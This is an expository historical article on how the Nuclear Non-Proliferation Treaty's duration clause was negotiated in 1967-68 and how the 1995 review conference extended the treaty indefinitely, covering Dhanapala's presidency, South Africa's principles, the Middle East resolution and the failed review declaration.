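# The 1995 indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and bargaining over how long a treaty lasts

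## The treaty's bargain and its original 25-year term

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), nearly all the countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, with a clause that postponed for 25 years the decision on how long it would last. At a conference in New York in May 1995, the parties made the treaty permanent without a vote. With that decision they adopted a stronger review process, a list of disarmament and nonproliferation goals, and a resolution on the Middle East. The decision is still disputed because critics hold that the non-nuclear states gave up their leverage for promises that the nuclear-weapon states did not keep, and because the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 closed without agreement on substance. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints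 the reports of both conferences.

### What each side promised

The treaty divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however advanced its industry.

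The nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to give nuclear explosives to anyone or help non-nuclear states build them. The non-nuclear states promise in Article II not to make or acquire such weapons. In Article III they also accept safeguards, which are inspections and audits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that material in civilian plants does not go into bombs. Article IV confirms every party's right to civilian nuclear energy.

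Article VI contains the disarmament promise. Each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control. The article names no weapon or measure and sets no deadline. The American and Soviet negotiators deliberately kept it vague, refusing requests from Burma, India and Romania for concrete disarmament steps. They agreed to a general duty to negotiate, and accepted Sweden's February 1968 proposal to add the words "at an early date" and an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament. Non-nuclear states thus took on an immediate duty that inspectors could check, while nuclear-weapon states took on a duty to negotiate.

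Two other provisions bear on how long a state remains bound. Article VIII.3 provided for a conference five years after entry into force to review how the treaty was working, including whether the parties were carrying out the purposes in its preamble. A majority of the parties could call further conferences at five-year intervals. UNODA's *The Eighth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2010), a press kit from the UN's disarmament office, treats the five-year cycle as settled practice. Bunn, who had been one of the American negotiators, describes the treaty's conferences as a buttress for Article VI in *The NPT and Options for Its Extension in 1995*.

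Article X.1 allows a state to withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and say in the notice what those events were.

### Two drafts without an end date

The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee negotiated the treaty in Geneva, with the United States and the Soviet Union as co-chairmen. Neither country wanted a fixed term. The American draft of August 1965 kept the treaty in force indefinitely, the Soviet draft of September 1965 provided for "unlimited duration", and the identical texts they submitted on 24 August 1967 also set no end date. This was usual for such treaties. *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a 1989 law article by Graham, cites the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and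 the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America, neither of which had an end date. States could accept that because each treaty also let them withdraw.

In a February 1967 background paper, quoted in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, US officials predicted that non-nuclear countries would object to a treaty of unlimited duration that set no date for the nuclear powers to halt the arms race. Their answer was the review conference. The United States had told some of its allies that non-nuclear states could use the conference to call on the nuclear powers to show that the treaty was leading towards disarmament and not merely preserving their monopoly.

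The allies were not satisfied with this. Early in 1967 Italy and Japan suggested that a party should be free to leave the treaty if five years passed without progress towards nuclear disarmament. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk and William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), told the Italian ambassador that the Soviet Union would never negotiate on that basis, and Rusk added that Italy seemed to be rejecting the whole idea of nonproliferation. According to ACDA (2025), the summary volume of the agency's own internal history, the promise of a five-year review did not entirely satisfy the non-nuclear countries.

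Even so, American diplomats were still offering reviews in place of a time limit in October 1967, when they backed a Japanese plan for a conference every five years, according to ACDA's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018). The Soviet ambassador in Washington saw no purpose in the plan. The following month Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman in Geneva, rejected regular reviews because they would contradict the idea of a treaty with no time limit.

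### The objectors and their motives

Resistance to a permanent treaty came mainly from Western Europe. Roberto Caracciolo, the Italian representative in Geneva, warned against locking future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed. The Swiss government, which had no seat on the committee, argued in a memorandum that nuclear science was moving too fast to foresee its military and economic consequences. It added that the non-nuclear states could not take responsibility for "tying their hands indefinitely" if the nuclear powers failed to limit their armaments. Switzerland wanted a fixed term, with a conference at the end to decide on renewal. West German officials worried about industry. In January 1967 the planning director of the foreign ministry in Bonn told an American counterpart that the treaty might keep German firms from keeping up with modern technology.

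Disarmament was therefore only part of the case, and for some governments perhaps the smaller part. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) write that Italy and West Germany feared that NATO might dissolve and wanted to keep open the option of a multilateral nuclear force, a proposed fleet under joint NATO ownership. In Graham's blunter reading, the objectors wanted to keep the right to run nuclear programmes outside the treaty, and even to obtain the bomb, without having to claim an emergency. Italy's ambassador in Washington gave a third reason, status. He told Rusk in August 1967 that a permanent commitment by the non-nuclear countries alone would imply a political disparity between them and the nuclear powers.

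The developing states that later made most use of the duration clause did little to win it. Onderco attributes the 25-year limit to the express demand of the United States' European allies, and the diplomatic record supports this. Egypt, then the United Arab Republic and a leading non-aligned member of the committee, supported unlimited duration in March 1967. When the 25-year clause appeared, its delegate said that Egypt would accept the text provided that it could not "in any way make possible the termination of the treaty" after 25 years. Views among the non-aligned varied. An American planning official expected India to want a treaty of only five years, and Tanzania complained that a 25-year term would keep developing countries technologically backward for that long. By 1995 the European allies had dropped their objections to unlimited duration, and the Non-Aligned Movement, the group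 of mostly developing states, had taken up the opposition to it.

### From "X years" to 25

On 24 October 1967 Italy formally proposed that the treaty last for "X years". It would then renew automatically for another term of the same length, except for governments that had given six months' notice of leaving. A departing state would not need to cite an extraordinary event or explain itself to the Security Council.

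The design dealt with two dangers that Graham sees in a plain fixed term. If a treaty expires on a set date unless its parties act, they may have to repeat the whole original negotiation. And a state that expects the ban to lapse on a known day has reason to be ready to build weapons the day after, if only because its neighbours may be. Automatic renewal removed the common expiry date, but each state could still withdraw at scheduled times, and its neighbours could prepare for that.

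Governments had discussed the length of the term well before Italy left it blank in its proposal. Italy had asked for 15 years in August, and in September its president spoke of 20; West Germany preferred between five and ten. Based on his June talks with the Soviet foreign minister, Rusk had already told the Italians that Moscow would probably not accept less than 25. On the day of the Italian proposal, members of the Soviet delegation told the Americans privately that they saw some merit in deciding on an extension after a suitably long period, but that anything under 25 years was not worth considering. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote the standard history of the negotiation, suggests that the figure reflected the age of the nuclear era, then barely 25 years old. That may have made it seem a natural length, but the American documents suggest a simpler reason, that 25 was the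 lowest number the Soviet side would discuss.

The right to leave was harder to settle. Three days before Italy's move, the American delegation had sent Washington two formulas. Under the first, a conference after 25 years would decide by majority whether parties could leave the treaty. The delegation doubted that this would satisfy Bonn or Rome, since a majority would almost certainly refuse if the treaty was working well. Under the second, every party would have a real right to leave after 25 years, once it had heard the conference's discussion. Washington chose the second, and Foster presented it to Roshchin on 2 December.

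The Soviet reply, which came in mid-January 1968, kept the conference and the 25-year period but left out the two sentences that gave each party the right to withdraw. ACDA (2018), a later part of the agency's history, records the exchange that followed. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, objected that withdrawal after 25 years would now depend either on the will of the majority or on the existing withdrawal clause, and that the change would dilute that clause's meaning. Roshchin answered that one article should not mention withdrawal twice, and that after 25 years it would not matter how anyone described it.

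This reason is weak, and concern about West Germany probably explains more. Soviet diplomats had fought for years to keep nuclear weapons out of German hands, and Roshchin had told Foster that West German membership was essential. A right to leave on notice in 1995 would have given Bonn a fixed date after which it could abandon the promise Moscow most wanted from it. The American delegation had a nearly complete treaty within reach for the first time. Fisher recommended putting the Soviet clause forward while reserving the right to reopen it, and on 18 January the co-chairmen presented identical drafts containing the duration clause in its final form.

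Italy tried once more in February 1968, proposing an amendment that would have let any party withdraw every 25 years. The United States and Canada criticised it heavily, and Rusk wrote to the Italian foreign minister that Washington had already met all of Italy's demands. Italy eventually voted for the treaty. The objectors got more of what they wanted on review conferences. Italy, Spain, West Germany and Romania all asked for automatic conferences every five years. The Soviet side first wanted the nuclear powers to have a veto over calling them, then suggested requiring a two-thirds majority. On 10 March Roshchin accepted Sweden's version, under which a simple majority of the parties could call one. American officials had offered reviews as a substitute for a time limit, but the treaty included both.

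### Reading Article X.2

The first of the clause's two sentences requires that "a conference shall be convened" 25 years after the treaty took effect, which meant 1995. The singular noun matters as much as the date, because the article provides for only one such conference. If the parties chose a fixed period, the text would not require them to meet again at the end of it to choose another.

The conference has to choose between keeping the treaty in force indefinitely and extending it for a further "fixed period or periods". The treaty could therefore have no end date, one further term, or a series of terms, but the conference could not end it immediately. Jayantha Dhanapala, who presided over the 1995 conference, and Rydell accordingly describe its task in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2005) as deciding how long to extend the treaty, not whether to extend it. A single short term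 would still come close to termination. Graham concedes that a one-week extension would satisfy the letter of the article, though he thinks it would violate its spirit. What a series of "periods" would mean in practice was unsettled, and the parties argued over it in 1995.

The second sentence gives the decision to "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty". Because the majority is of all parties, an absence or abstention has the same effect as a no vote. With 178 parties in 1995, any option needed 90 votes. The nuclear-weapon states had no veto over the extension, whereas an amendment to the treaty requires the approval of all of them and of every party on the IAEA's governing board. Graham infers from this difference that a majority could choose the length of the extension but could not attach new obligations to it, since that would amend the treaty by an easier route than the one the parties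 had agreed. The majority rule also fell short of what Italy had wanted, a right that each government could use alone, because the non-nuclear states could make their choice only together.

Article X.2 does not specify what happens if no option wins a majority. In December 1967, after Foster had presented the American formula, Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation asked whether the treaty would continue or lapse if the conference could not decide. The Americans thought this unlikely and supposed that the conference would sit until it reached a decision. They then asked Washington for permission to tell the Soviet side that the treaty would stay in force in the meantime, since the draft specified no fixed duration. Six weeks later the co-chairmen put forward a text that did not address the question. Graham, who was ACDA's general counsel when he wrote, maintained that the treaty would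 continue in that case. But in 1988 the prime minister of India, which had never joined the treaty, and the delegate of Nigeria, a party to it, both told the United Nations that it would expire in 1995.

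## How the 1995 conference made the treaty permanent

Article X.2 fixed the date of the decision and the majority it needed, but the parties still had to agree on a procedure for making it. They gave this task to a Preparatory Committee, which met for a week at a time in New York in May 1993 and January 1994, in Geneva in September 1994, and in New York again in January 1995. Review conferences normally had three such meetings. The 1995 conference had four, plus two days of talks just before it, but still opened without a complete set of voting rules.

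### Four preparatory meetings

The first two meetings settled who would preside. Indonesia, which coordinated the Non-Aligned Movement, nominated Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who had chaired the disarmament committee at the 1985 review conference. Poland had planned to nominate a candidate for the Eastern European states but gave way at the January 1994 meeting, which left Dhanapala fifteen months to sound out governments. At that meeting the parties also agreed to make "every effort" to decide by consensus and to vote only if that failed, although the treaty required only a majority. Dhanapala and Rydell write that consensus was the aim behind everything Dhanapala did as president from then on, because he believed that a divisive vote would damage the treaty whichever option won.

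The Geneva meeting went badly for the supporters of permanence. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti 2020), an oral history of the conference, recounts that barely half the parties attended. This alarmed Western diplomats because absences would count against them. Iran then asked in what order the conference would take the proposals if there were several, and what would happen if none won a majority. Western delegations resisted these questions because they did not want to concede that there were several valid options. *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that followed the talks, called the questions legitimate. That seems right, since Article X.2 lists options but gives no method of choosing among them. Iran also objected to deciding on extension before the committees had finished reviewing the treaty's record.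 The parties agreed to put the review first, but the conference did not keep to that order.

By the eve of the conference, delegates had agreed on most of a voting rule. If there was no consensus by 10 May, they would vote on all the extension proposals at once, drop the least popular if none had a majority, and vote again. The Western and Eastern European groups wanted an open ballot, while most Non-Aligned states wanted a secret one to shield governments from pressure. Talks on 14 and 15 April did not settle this, so the conference opened on 17 April under provisional rules. It adopted the final rules on 10 May, by which time nobody expected to use them.

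### The Pretoria briefing

South Africa had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal, joined the treaty in 1991, and entered the Non-Aligned Movement only in 1994, after Nelson Mandela became president. At the Geneva meeting, the chairman asked its delegation for a legal analysis of the extension options. Peter Goosen, the foreign ministry official responsible for nuclear matters, presented it in January 1995. One option was a series of terms, each beginning only if the parties voted for it. Other delegates mistook this option for South Africa's policy, but the government did not yet have one, according to *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026). Its author, Jean du Preez, was then the ministry's desk officer for the treaty. In a February memorandum to the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, he recommended renewal by vote, with terms of 15 years, and advised keeping the position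 quiet so that South Africa could mediate. Nzo never formally approved the memorandum.

That month Mandela received letters from President Clinton and from Colin Powell, the retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, asking him to support indefinite extension. The letters reached du Preez through the office of the deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, and prompted a meeting at the Diplomatic Guest House in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April, two weeks before the conference. Goosen showed Mbeki a chart of five options. The treaty could become permanent, run for one last fixed term, or run for successive terms. Successive terms could come with automatic renewal, renewal by vote, or conditions, such as progress towards disarmament, that each review conference would set and check.

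Nzo preferred a limited extension. His adviser Abdul Minty argued for a single fixed term because he thought South Africa should stand with the Non-Aligned Movement. Mbeki overruled both men, which surprised the foreign ministry officials. He held that the treaty was too important to risk, and that freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation was comparable to a basic human right. South Africa would support indefinite extension without conditions. It would base that support on a set of "principles", which Goosen and du Preez had one night to write. The principles would carry moral weight, but the treaty's existence would not depend on them.

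The paper listed eight points, drawn largely from the treaty: non-proliferation, safeguards, access to peaceful nuclear energy, a ban on producing bomb material, cuts in arsenals, a test ban, nuclear-weapon-free zones (regions whose states agree to keep nuclear weapons out), and assurances that nuclear-weapon states would not attack states without such weapons. It also proposed a committee to study how to strengthen the review process.

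Du Preez was one of the two drafters and writes from his own notes, so his is the closest account there is of the decision, though he has a stake in how it is told. He denies that American pressure moved Mbeki. The former diplomats whom Onderco and Nuti brought together in Rotterdam in 2018 looked for the origins of the principles in exchanges between governments before the conference, so the idea may not have begun that night in Pretoria. Onderco and Nuti found that Western governments had planned their lobbying and voting tactics in detail. Those governments knew they would have to offer something in return for making the treaty permanent, but had not worked out what.

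### Nzo's speech and the Bandung meeting

Just before the conference, Goosen and du Preez went from Pretoria to New York for a meeting of senior Non-Aligned officials. They could not persuade the movement to adopt their new position, but only prevent it from uniting behind renewable 25-year terms, and it entered the conference with no common policy on extension.

Nzo spoke on 19 April, the second day of the general debate. Members of his delegation had wanted to follow the emerging Non-Aligned line, and tried until the last moment to reach Mbeki and have the speech changed. Nzo announced that South Africa supported indefinite extension "in principle". He rejected both extension for a single fixed period and conditions on the treaty's future, describing each as a way of terminating the treaty. He also opposed a vote, arguing that a simple majority would weaken the treaty. He then proposed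 the principles, which would serve as a "yardstick" for the conduct of all parties at every later review conference without amending the treaty.

The principles appealed to Dhanapala because they accompanied the extension without making it conditional. The nuclear-weapon states, as Onderco and Nuti stress, would not accept anything that looked like a condition, while many other governments would not accept a permanent treaty with nothing attached. Dhanapala called the South Africans to his office and asked for a draft.

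The Non-Aligned Movement had one more chance to agree on a position when its coordinating bureau met at ministerial level in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, in the second week of the conference. (Du Preez remembers the meeting as earlier, but the Acronym Institute's 1995 report and Dhanapala's account both put it in that week.) Renewable 25-year terms had support there, but Benin and South Africa led the argument for permanence, and the ministers went home without a common position. That left more than half the treaty's parties as what Onderco and Nuti call free agents, and the supporters of permanence could approach them one at a time.

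Dhanapala blames weak leadership and a late start. As president-designate he had felt bound to stay out of the movement's debates, and the other side recruited the movement's members before the movement had a policy to offer them. The Acronym Institute doubted that a common position had ever been feasible. More than a hundred of the movement's members belonged to the treaty, and they had different regional and economic interests and different ties to the large powers. Only about 60 countries had nuclear facilities or programmes, and to many of the others the question was remote. Both explanations may be true. A better-organised movement might have agreed on something in 1994, but by late April 1995 too many of its members had already made promises.

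### Dhanapala's consultations

Meanwhile, three main committees had begun to review how the parties had carried out the treaty since 1990. Dhanapala left that work to their chairmen and concentrated on the extension. He met every delegation that had not declared a position in the general debate, and concluded that a majority favoured indefinite extension and that many of those governments also wanted more disarmament. He himself had preferred 25-year terms with automatic renewal. From the end of the second week, he worked mainly on what would accompany a permanent treaty.

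Dhanapala did this in a group called the President's Consultations, modelled on one that Mohamed Shaker had used as president in 1985. He chose its 25 members: the five nuclear-weapon states, the coordinators of the regional and political groups, states whose diplomats held conference posts, and others whose views he thought the talks needed, among them Egypt, Iran, Mexico and South Africa. He left out Finland, Argentina and Peru, despite their good records, to keep the group small. Nigeria is also missing from his list, although its ambassador, Isaac Ayewah, chaired the committee on disarmament and the countries of the other two committee chairmen had seats. Dhanapala asked the coordinators to report to their groups and bring him the groups' reactions. Even so, Onderco and Nuti observe that most states took no part in the drafting.

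South Africa's paper on principles went through 11 versions, including the one South Africa wrote for Dhanapala. By 30 April the group was on the eighth, which still had a section on the review process. Dhanapala moved that section into a separate text so that the group could agree on it sooner. Du Preez writes that the group settled the principles on 3 May, keeping all eight Pretoria points and adding one on universality, meaning that every state would join the treaty. On 8 May, however, Indonesia proposed a list of disarmament objectives for the paper on reviews. The negotiators put objectives into the principles instead, which is how the title became "Principles and Objectives". Dhanapala finished his draft the next day.

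Indonesia had more influence on how the texts fit together. Its foreign minister, Ali Alatas, came to New York from Bandung and met Dhanapala on 5 May. He asked for explicit links between the documents so that nobody could later treat the extension as a separate event. By the deadline that evening, there were three proposals. Canada, with more than a hundred co-sponsors, proposed plain indefinite extension. Mexico wanted indefinite extension with a list of disarmament measures, and Indonesia and ten other states wanted renewable 25-year terms. On Monday 8 May, Dhanapala noted that none of the three had consensus, obtained a 48-hour delay, and presented his own package to the groups.

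### Decision 1: the review process

The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document* (1995) contains the adopted texts. In Decision 1 the parties agreed to keep holding a review conference every five years, with the next in 2000. From 1997 the Preparatory Committee would meet in each of the three years before a conference, normally for ten working days, and a fourth time in the conference year if necessary. The parties would therefore meet in four years out of every five, which Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador, compared to visiting the dentist when he addressed the delegates.

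The meetings' mandate changed more than their schedule. Earlier preparatory meetings had dealt mostly with agendas, posts and costs. The new ones were to consider "principles, objectives and ways" to promote full implementation of the treaty and universal membership, including those in Decision 2, and to make recommendations to the review conference. In his last draft, Dhanapala moved this task ahead of the procedural work to show that it mattered more. The review conferences were to "look forward as well as back", judging the past five years and identifying where the parties should seek further progress. They kept their three main committees and could set up smaller bodies within them for particular issues.

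Germany supplied a two-page outline for Decision 1 on 1 May, including the instruction to look forward as well as back, and Indonesia had the preparatory meetings lengthened from one week to ten days. The final text left out South Africa's suggestion of a standing committee to work on the review process between conferences. It also left out Mexico's proposals for machinery for negotiating between conferences and for goals with specific time frames wherever possible. The strengthened process consisted of more frequent meetings with a wider agenda. The meetings could recommend and evaluate, but Decision 1 gave them no power over a state that missed a goal.

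### Decision 2: principles and objectives

Decision 2 has 20 paragraphs under seven headings. The critics of permanence cared most about its "programme of action" on disarmament, which has three items, each looser than the one before.

The first was a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, was to complete it "no later than 1996". It was the decision's only disarmament measure with a deadline, and the nuclear-weapon states had reason to think they could meet it. Talks were under way, the United States had dropped its demand for a right to leave the test ban after ten years, and on 6 April Britain and France had given up their claim to an exemption for safety tests. Until the ban took effect, the nuclear-weapon states were to exercise "utmost restraint". This was weaker than the moratorium many non-nuclear states had asked for,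 because each government could judge for itself how much testing restraint allowed.

The second item was a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs. Negotiations were to begin immediately and reach an "early conclusion", with no year given. The Conference on Disarmament had agreed on a mandate for these talks only on 23 March. Delegates in the disarmament committee could not agree on what to do about the large existing stocks.

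The nuclear-weapon states were to pursue "systematic and progressive efforts to reduce nuclear weapons globally", with elimination as the ultimate goal. This commitment went beyond Article VI in one respect, since it called for efforts to reduce weapons, while Article VI calls for negotiations. But it set no number, date or order of steps, so a government that made modest cuts at long intervals could plausibly say that it was complying. All states, including those without nuclear weapons, were to pursue general and complete disarmament.

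The remaining paragraphs of Decision 2 mix promises to the non-nuclear states with demands on them. The parties would welcome more nuclear-weapon-free zones by 2000, and gave priority to regions of tension such as the Middle East. On 11 April, the five nuclear-weapon states had supported a Security Council resolution on security assurances, which the Non-Aligned thought inadequate because it did not legally bind those five states. Decision 2 provides that further steps "should be considered" and "could" take the form of a binding instrument.

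Suppliers were to require full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all of a country's nuclear material, before making any new deal to supply a non-nuclear state. The parties also agreed to improve the agency's ability to detect undeclared activities. Decision 2 also made a smaller change, which Kimball and Rydell (2020) point out in *The NPT in 1995*. Article IV of the treaty ties the right to nuclear energy to Articles I and II, while Decision 2 ties it to Article III as well, and so to safeguards.

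The draft of 30 April still included Nzo's "yardstick", but the final text does not. The preamble instead expresses a wish to see "progress, achievements and shortcomings evaluated periodically" in the review process. The decision therefore kept the idea, though its provisions are mostly worded with "should".

### Decision 3: "as a majority exists"

Dhanapala wrote the extension decision himself. On 1 May he drafted an outline by hand, with twelve introductory paragraphs and nothing yet under the heading for the decision. He left it in confidence with two Sri Lankan colleagues while he attended to his other post, as ambassador in Washington. By 7 May the draft had four introductory paragraphs and a one-sentence decision, under which the conference would decide "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension and the treaty would accordingly continue in force.

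Some governments objected to those two words because they were ready to agree that a majority wanted permanence, but not to be counted as wanting it themselves. Dhanapala therefore removed the words. The operative sentence of his new draft, dated 9 May and issued as the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), says that, "as a majority exists among States party to the Treaty for its indefinite extension", the treaty shall continue in force indefinitely. The parties adopted that sentence two days later with only a trivial change.

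The first half of the sentence records that a majority favored indefinite extension, which the length of Canada's list of sponsors made hard to dispute. The second half states what follows from that majority under Article X.2. A government that preferred a fixed term could let the sentence pass without endorsing permanence, because it had to concede only that it was outnumbered. As Kimball and Rydell put it, "there was a consensus that a majority existed". The supporters of permanence obtained a decision in the terms of the treaty without having to count votes.

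In the preamble, the parties made the link that Alatas had asked for by emphasising the decisions on reviews and on principles. Dhanapala described those two decisions as politically binding and the extension as legally binding, and the parties later disagreed about what that distinction meant.

### The Middle East resolution

The three decisions were nearly ready on 9 May when fourteen Arab states proposed a resolution on Israel, which had never joined the treaty and which most governments believed to have nuclear weapons. Egypt had been pressing the issue for more than a year. In 1994 its officials had warned Washington that Egypt would not back a permanent or long extension unless Israel first took a "concrete step" towards joining. Israel would not commit itself until there was peace in the region. Talks involving presidents Mubarak and Clinton, and later Vice President Al Gore, changed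 neither position.

The Arab draft expressed deep concern about Israel's nuclear facilities, which had no IAEA safeguards, and called on Israel by name to join the treaty without delay. It also called for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and invited the nuclear-weapon states to give security guarantees to the treaty's members in the region. Dhanapala had not been part of the negotiations on the subject, which had stalled. Egypt's ambassador, Nabil Elaraby, an old friend of his, asked him to find a way out.

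Delegates could not agree on whether to name Israel. The Acronym Institute recorded that the United States had already refused to allow explicit condemnation of Israel in the disarmament committee. One proposed compromise was to name every state in the region that was outside the treaty, which would have listed Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates alongside Israel, but that also failed. Dhanapala obtained another 24 hours and found a solution in the report of the committee on peaceful uses, where delegates had accepted a call on "those remaining States not parties to the Treaty" to join it. A text using that phrase could apply to Israel without naming it.

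The Arab states would not sponsor the softened version, so Dhanapala asked Graham whether the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom would sponsor it together. These three are the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, and their sponsorship gave the text authority that partly made up for its weaker wording. They also had a pressing reason to agree, since Egypt, according to Onderco and Nuti, was threatening to call for a vote, which by then everyone was trying to avoid. Onderco and Nuti think the treaty would have become permanent even without the resolution. Dhanapala does not believe that, without it, the extension could have passed without a vote. The two judgments are compatible, because Egypt could prevent the extension from passing without a vote but could not stop the extension itself.

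In the adopted resolution, the parties note "with concern" that unsafeguarded nuclear facilities still exist in the Middle East. They call on "all States of the Middle East that have not yet done so, without exception" to join the treaty and accept full-scope safeguards. Egypt pointed out after the adoption that only Israel had such facilities, so delegates would have understood which state the passage meant. The parties also call on states in the region to take practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems. All treaty members, especially the nuclear-weapon states, are to make their "utmost efforts" to establish the zone early. The resolution sets no deadline for the zone and assigns nobody to convene the talks.

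### 11 May

According to the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), final consultations delayed the start of the 11 May session by more than two hours. Dhanapala read out Article X.2 and listed the three rival proposals. He then introduced three drafts of his own, which he presented as the outcome of long discussions that had drawn on all three proposals. He acknowledged that not all 175 delegations could have taken part in those discussions.

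Then he said that a majority clearly supported the extension, so no vote was needed. He proposed that the conference adopt the three drafts together unless he heard an objection. He heard none, and the treaty became permanent. The sponsors of the earlier proposals did not pursue them.

The Middle East resolution took a little longer. Delegations had received it only that morning, and only in English, so the conference first waived its rule requiring 24 hours' notice. Dhanapala then read out an amendment to the opening paragraph, which endorsed the Middle East peace process. Because Iran objected to that process, the new wording also credited "other efforts" with contributing to a zone free of such weapons. The conference adopted the resolution without a vote, and Dhanapala recalls bringing down his gavel with remarkable speed.

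He opened the floor for explanations only afterwards, and twelve delegations spoke. France, Japan and Canada welcomed the result, and South Africa said that the package allowed it to support indefinite extension. Syria, Malaysia, Nigeria and Egypt put on record that they did not support it, though none of them had objected when an objection would have forced a vote. North Korea had announced two days earlier that it would take no part in adopting decisions, so the Acronym Institute counts 174 states as participants. The decision is therefore accurately described as adopted "without a vote". China called it unanimous, which it was not, and Malaysia denied that there had been a consensus.

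### The review that failed

The parties still had to finish the other half of their task, a declaration on how well they had carried out the treaty since 1990. The committees on safeguards and on peaceful uses had agreed on nearly everything. The disarmament committee had met twelve times and produced a 32-page text full of square brackets, which mark wording delegates have not accepted.

There were eight versions of a paragraph on nuclear cooperation within alliances. Mexico had surprised the committee by asking whether American help for the British weapons programme broke Article I, and whether NATO was handing over control of nuclear weapons when it trained pilots from non-nuclear allies to carry them. The United States, Britain and the allies concerned replied that their arrangements complied with the treaty. On disarmament, the delegates could not agree on whether the nuclear arms race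 had ended. The nuclear-weapon states, apart from China, pointed to recent treaties and cuts. The Non-Aligned states replied that stockpiles were larger than in 1970. Austria, Ireland and Sweden refused to join a European Union statement that the arms race had ended.

By the early evening of 12 May, the last day, 19 paragraphs on Article VI were still in brackets, along with eleven on Articles I and II and a handful on safeguards and the Middle East. Dhanapala chaired a last round of talks himself. He explored recording the disagreements in a separate part of the document, an approach that had saved the 1985 conference, but the delegates would not accept it. He opened the closing session at 10:30 p.m., and the conference ended without a declaration. Its *Final Document* included the three committee reports as they had stood several days earlier, without the compromises reached since.

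Participants have offered several explanations. Du Preez says that the disarmament committee was "orphaned" when delegations moved their most senior diplomats into the president's group. Graham thought that Ayewah had run the committee like a court trying the nuclear-weapon states. Dhanapala agrees that Ayewah was not a neutral broker but doubts that different people would have produced a different result. He thinks both sides preferred no declaration to a diluted one. The Non-Aligned had already given way on the extension and the principles and would not do so again, while the nuclear-weapon states had the permanent treaty they wanted and little reason to make further concessions. Dhanapala's explanation is the most convincing, because although time did run out, the other two committees faced the same deadline and came close to finishing.

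## The case for a permanent treaty

The governments that supported indefinite extension in 1995 disagreed about what should come with it. The United States, Russia and most European states wanted permanence without conditions. Canada and South Africa also wanted permanence, but with agreed goals against which the parties could judge the nuclear-weapon states at every review. Canada called this "permanence with accountability", which later became a name for the whole 1995 package, as did "indefinite extension plus" (Selezneva, 2025).

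### Permanence without conditions

A non-nuclear state that joins the treaty gives up the bomb, but so do its neighbours, which are often the countries it has most reason to fear. For *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*, Welsh (1995) interviewed delegates in the last week of the conference and just afterwards. Lawrence Scheinman, an assistant director of ACDA, told her that the treaty was not a "we-they proposition", because all its members gained from it. If so, a non-nuclear state that threatens to let the treaty lapse is threatening its own security. Goosen said that South Africa, which had owned nuclear weapons, felt safer without them. Pakistan considered the treaty discriminatory and would not sign unless India did, but even it favoured making the treaty permanent for the sake of global stability. As a non-member, Pakistan could benefit from other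 countries' restraint without promising any itself.

The argument for a permanent treaty is weaker where a feared neighbour is outside it. Speaking for Egypt on 11 May, Elaraby said that indefinite extension meant asking the other states of the Middle East to accept permanent obligations while Israel accepted none.

The second argument was that states might start preparing for the treaty's end well before it expired. In a March 1995 speech, President Clinton warned that countries that had given up the nuclear option would think again if the extension failed. Robert Einhorn, an American arms control specialist, describes how this might happen in PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025), a collection of views from a Russian research institute. A state that doubts the treaty will survive has reason to acquire enrichment or reprocessing plants, which serve civilian reactors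 but can also produce bomb material. The treaty allows such plants under inspection, so the state could prepare without breaking it. Because the plants take years to build, the state would have to start long before the treaty expired, and its neighbours would see it doing so.

Einhorn also argues that the treaty's expiry would do far more damage than one member's withdrawal. When North Korea withdrew, the United States strengthened its commitment to defend its allies in the region, which gave them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. If the treaty expired, every non-nuclear state would be free of its promise on the same day, including many without a nuclear-armed ally.

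The treaty's first 25 years give this argument only partial support. Every party knew that a decision was due in 1995, yet Goosen counted only two violations in that time, and the number of states close to having a bomb had fallen. Perhaps few governments prepared for the treaty's end because few expected it. Permanence has not ended hedging either, since Iran built its enrichment plants after 1995. The argument is strongest against a single fixed term, which the Russian scholar Ildar Akhtamzyan calls a death sentence for the treaty. It is weaker against automatic renewal, under which the treaty would end only if a majority acted to stop it.

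Permanence also had practical advantages. Scheinman pointed out that many safeguards agreements lasted only as long as the treaty did, so extending the treaty indefinitely also extended the inspections under those agreements. Governments and companies could also plan nuclear energy programmes, which run for decades, knowing which rules would apply.

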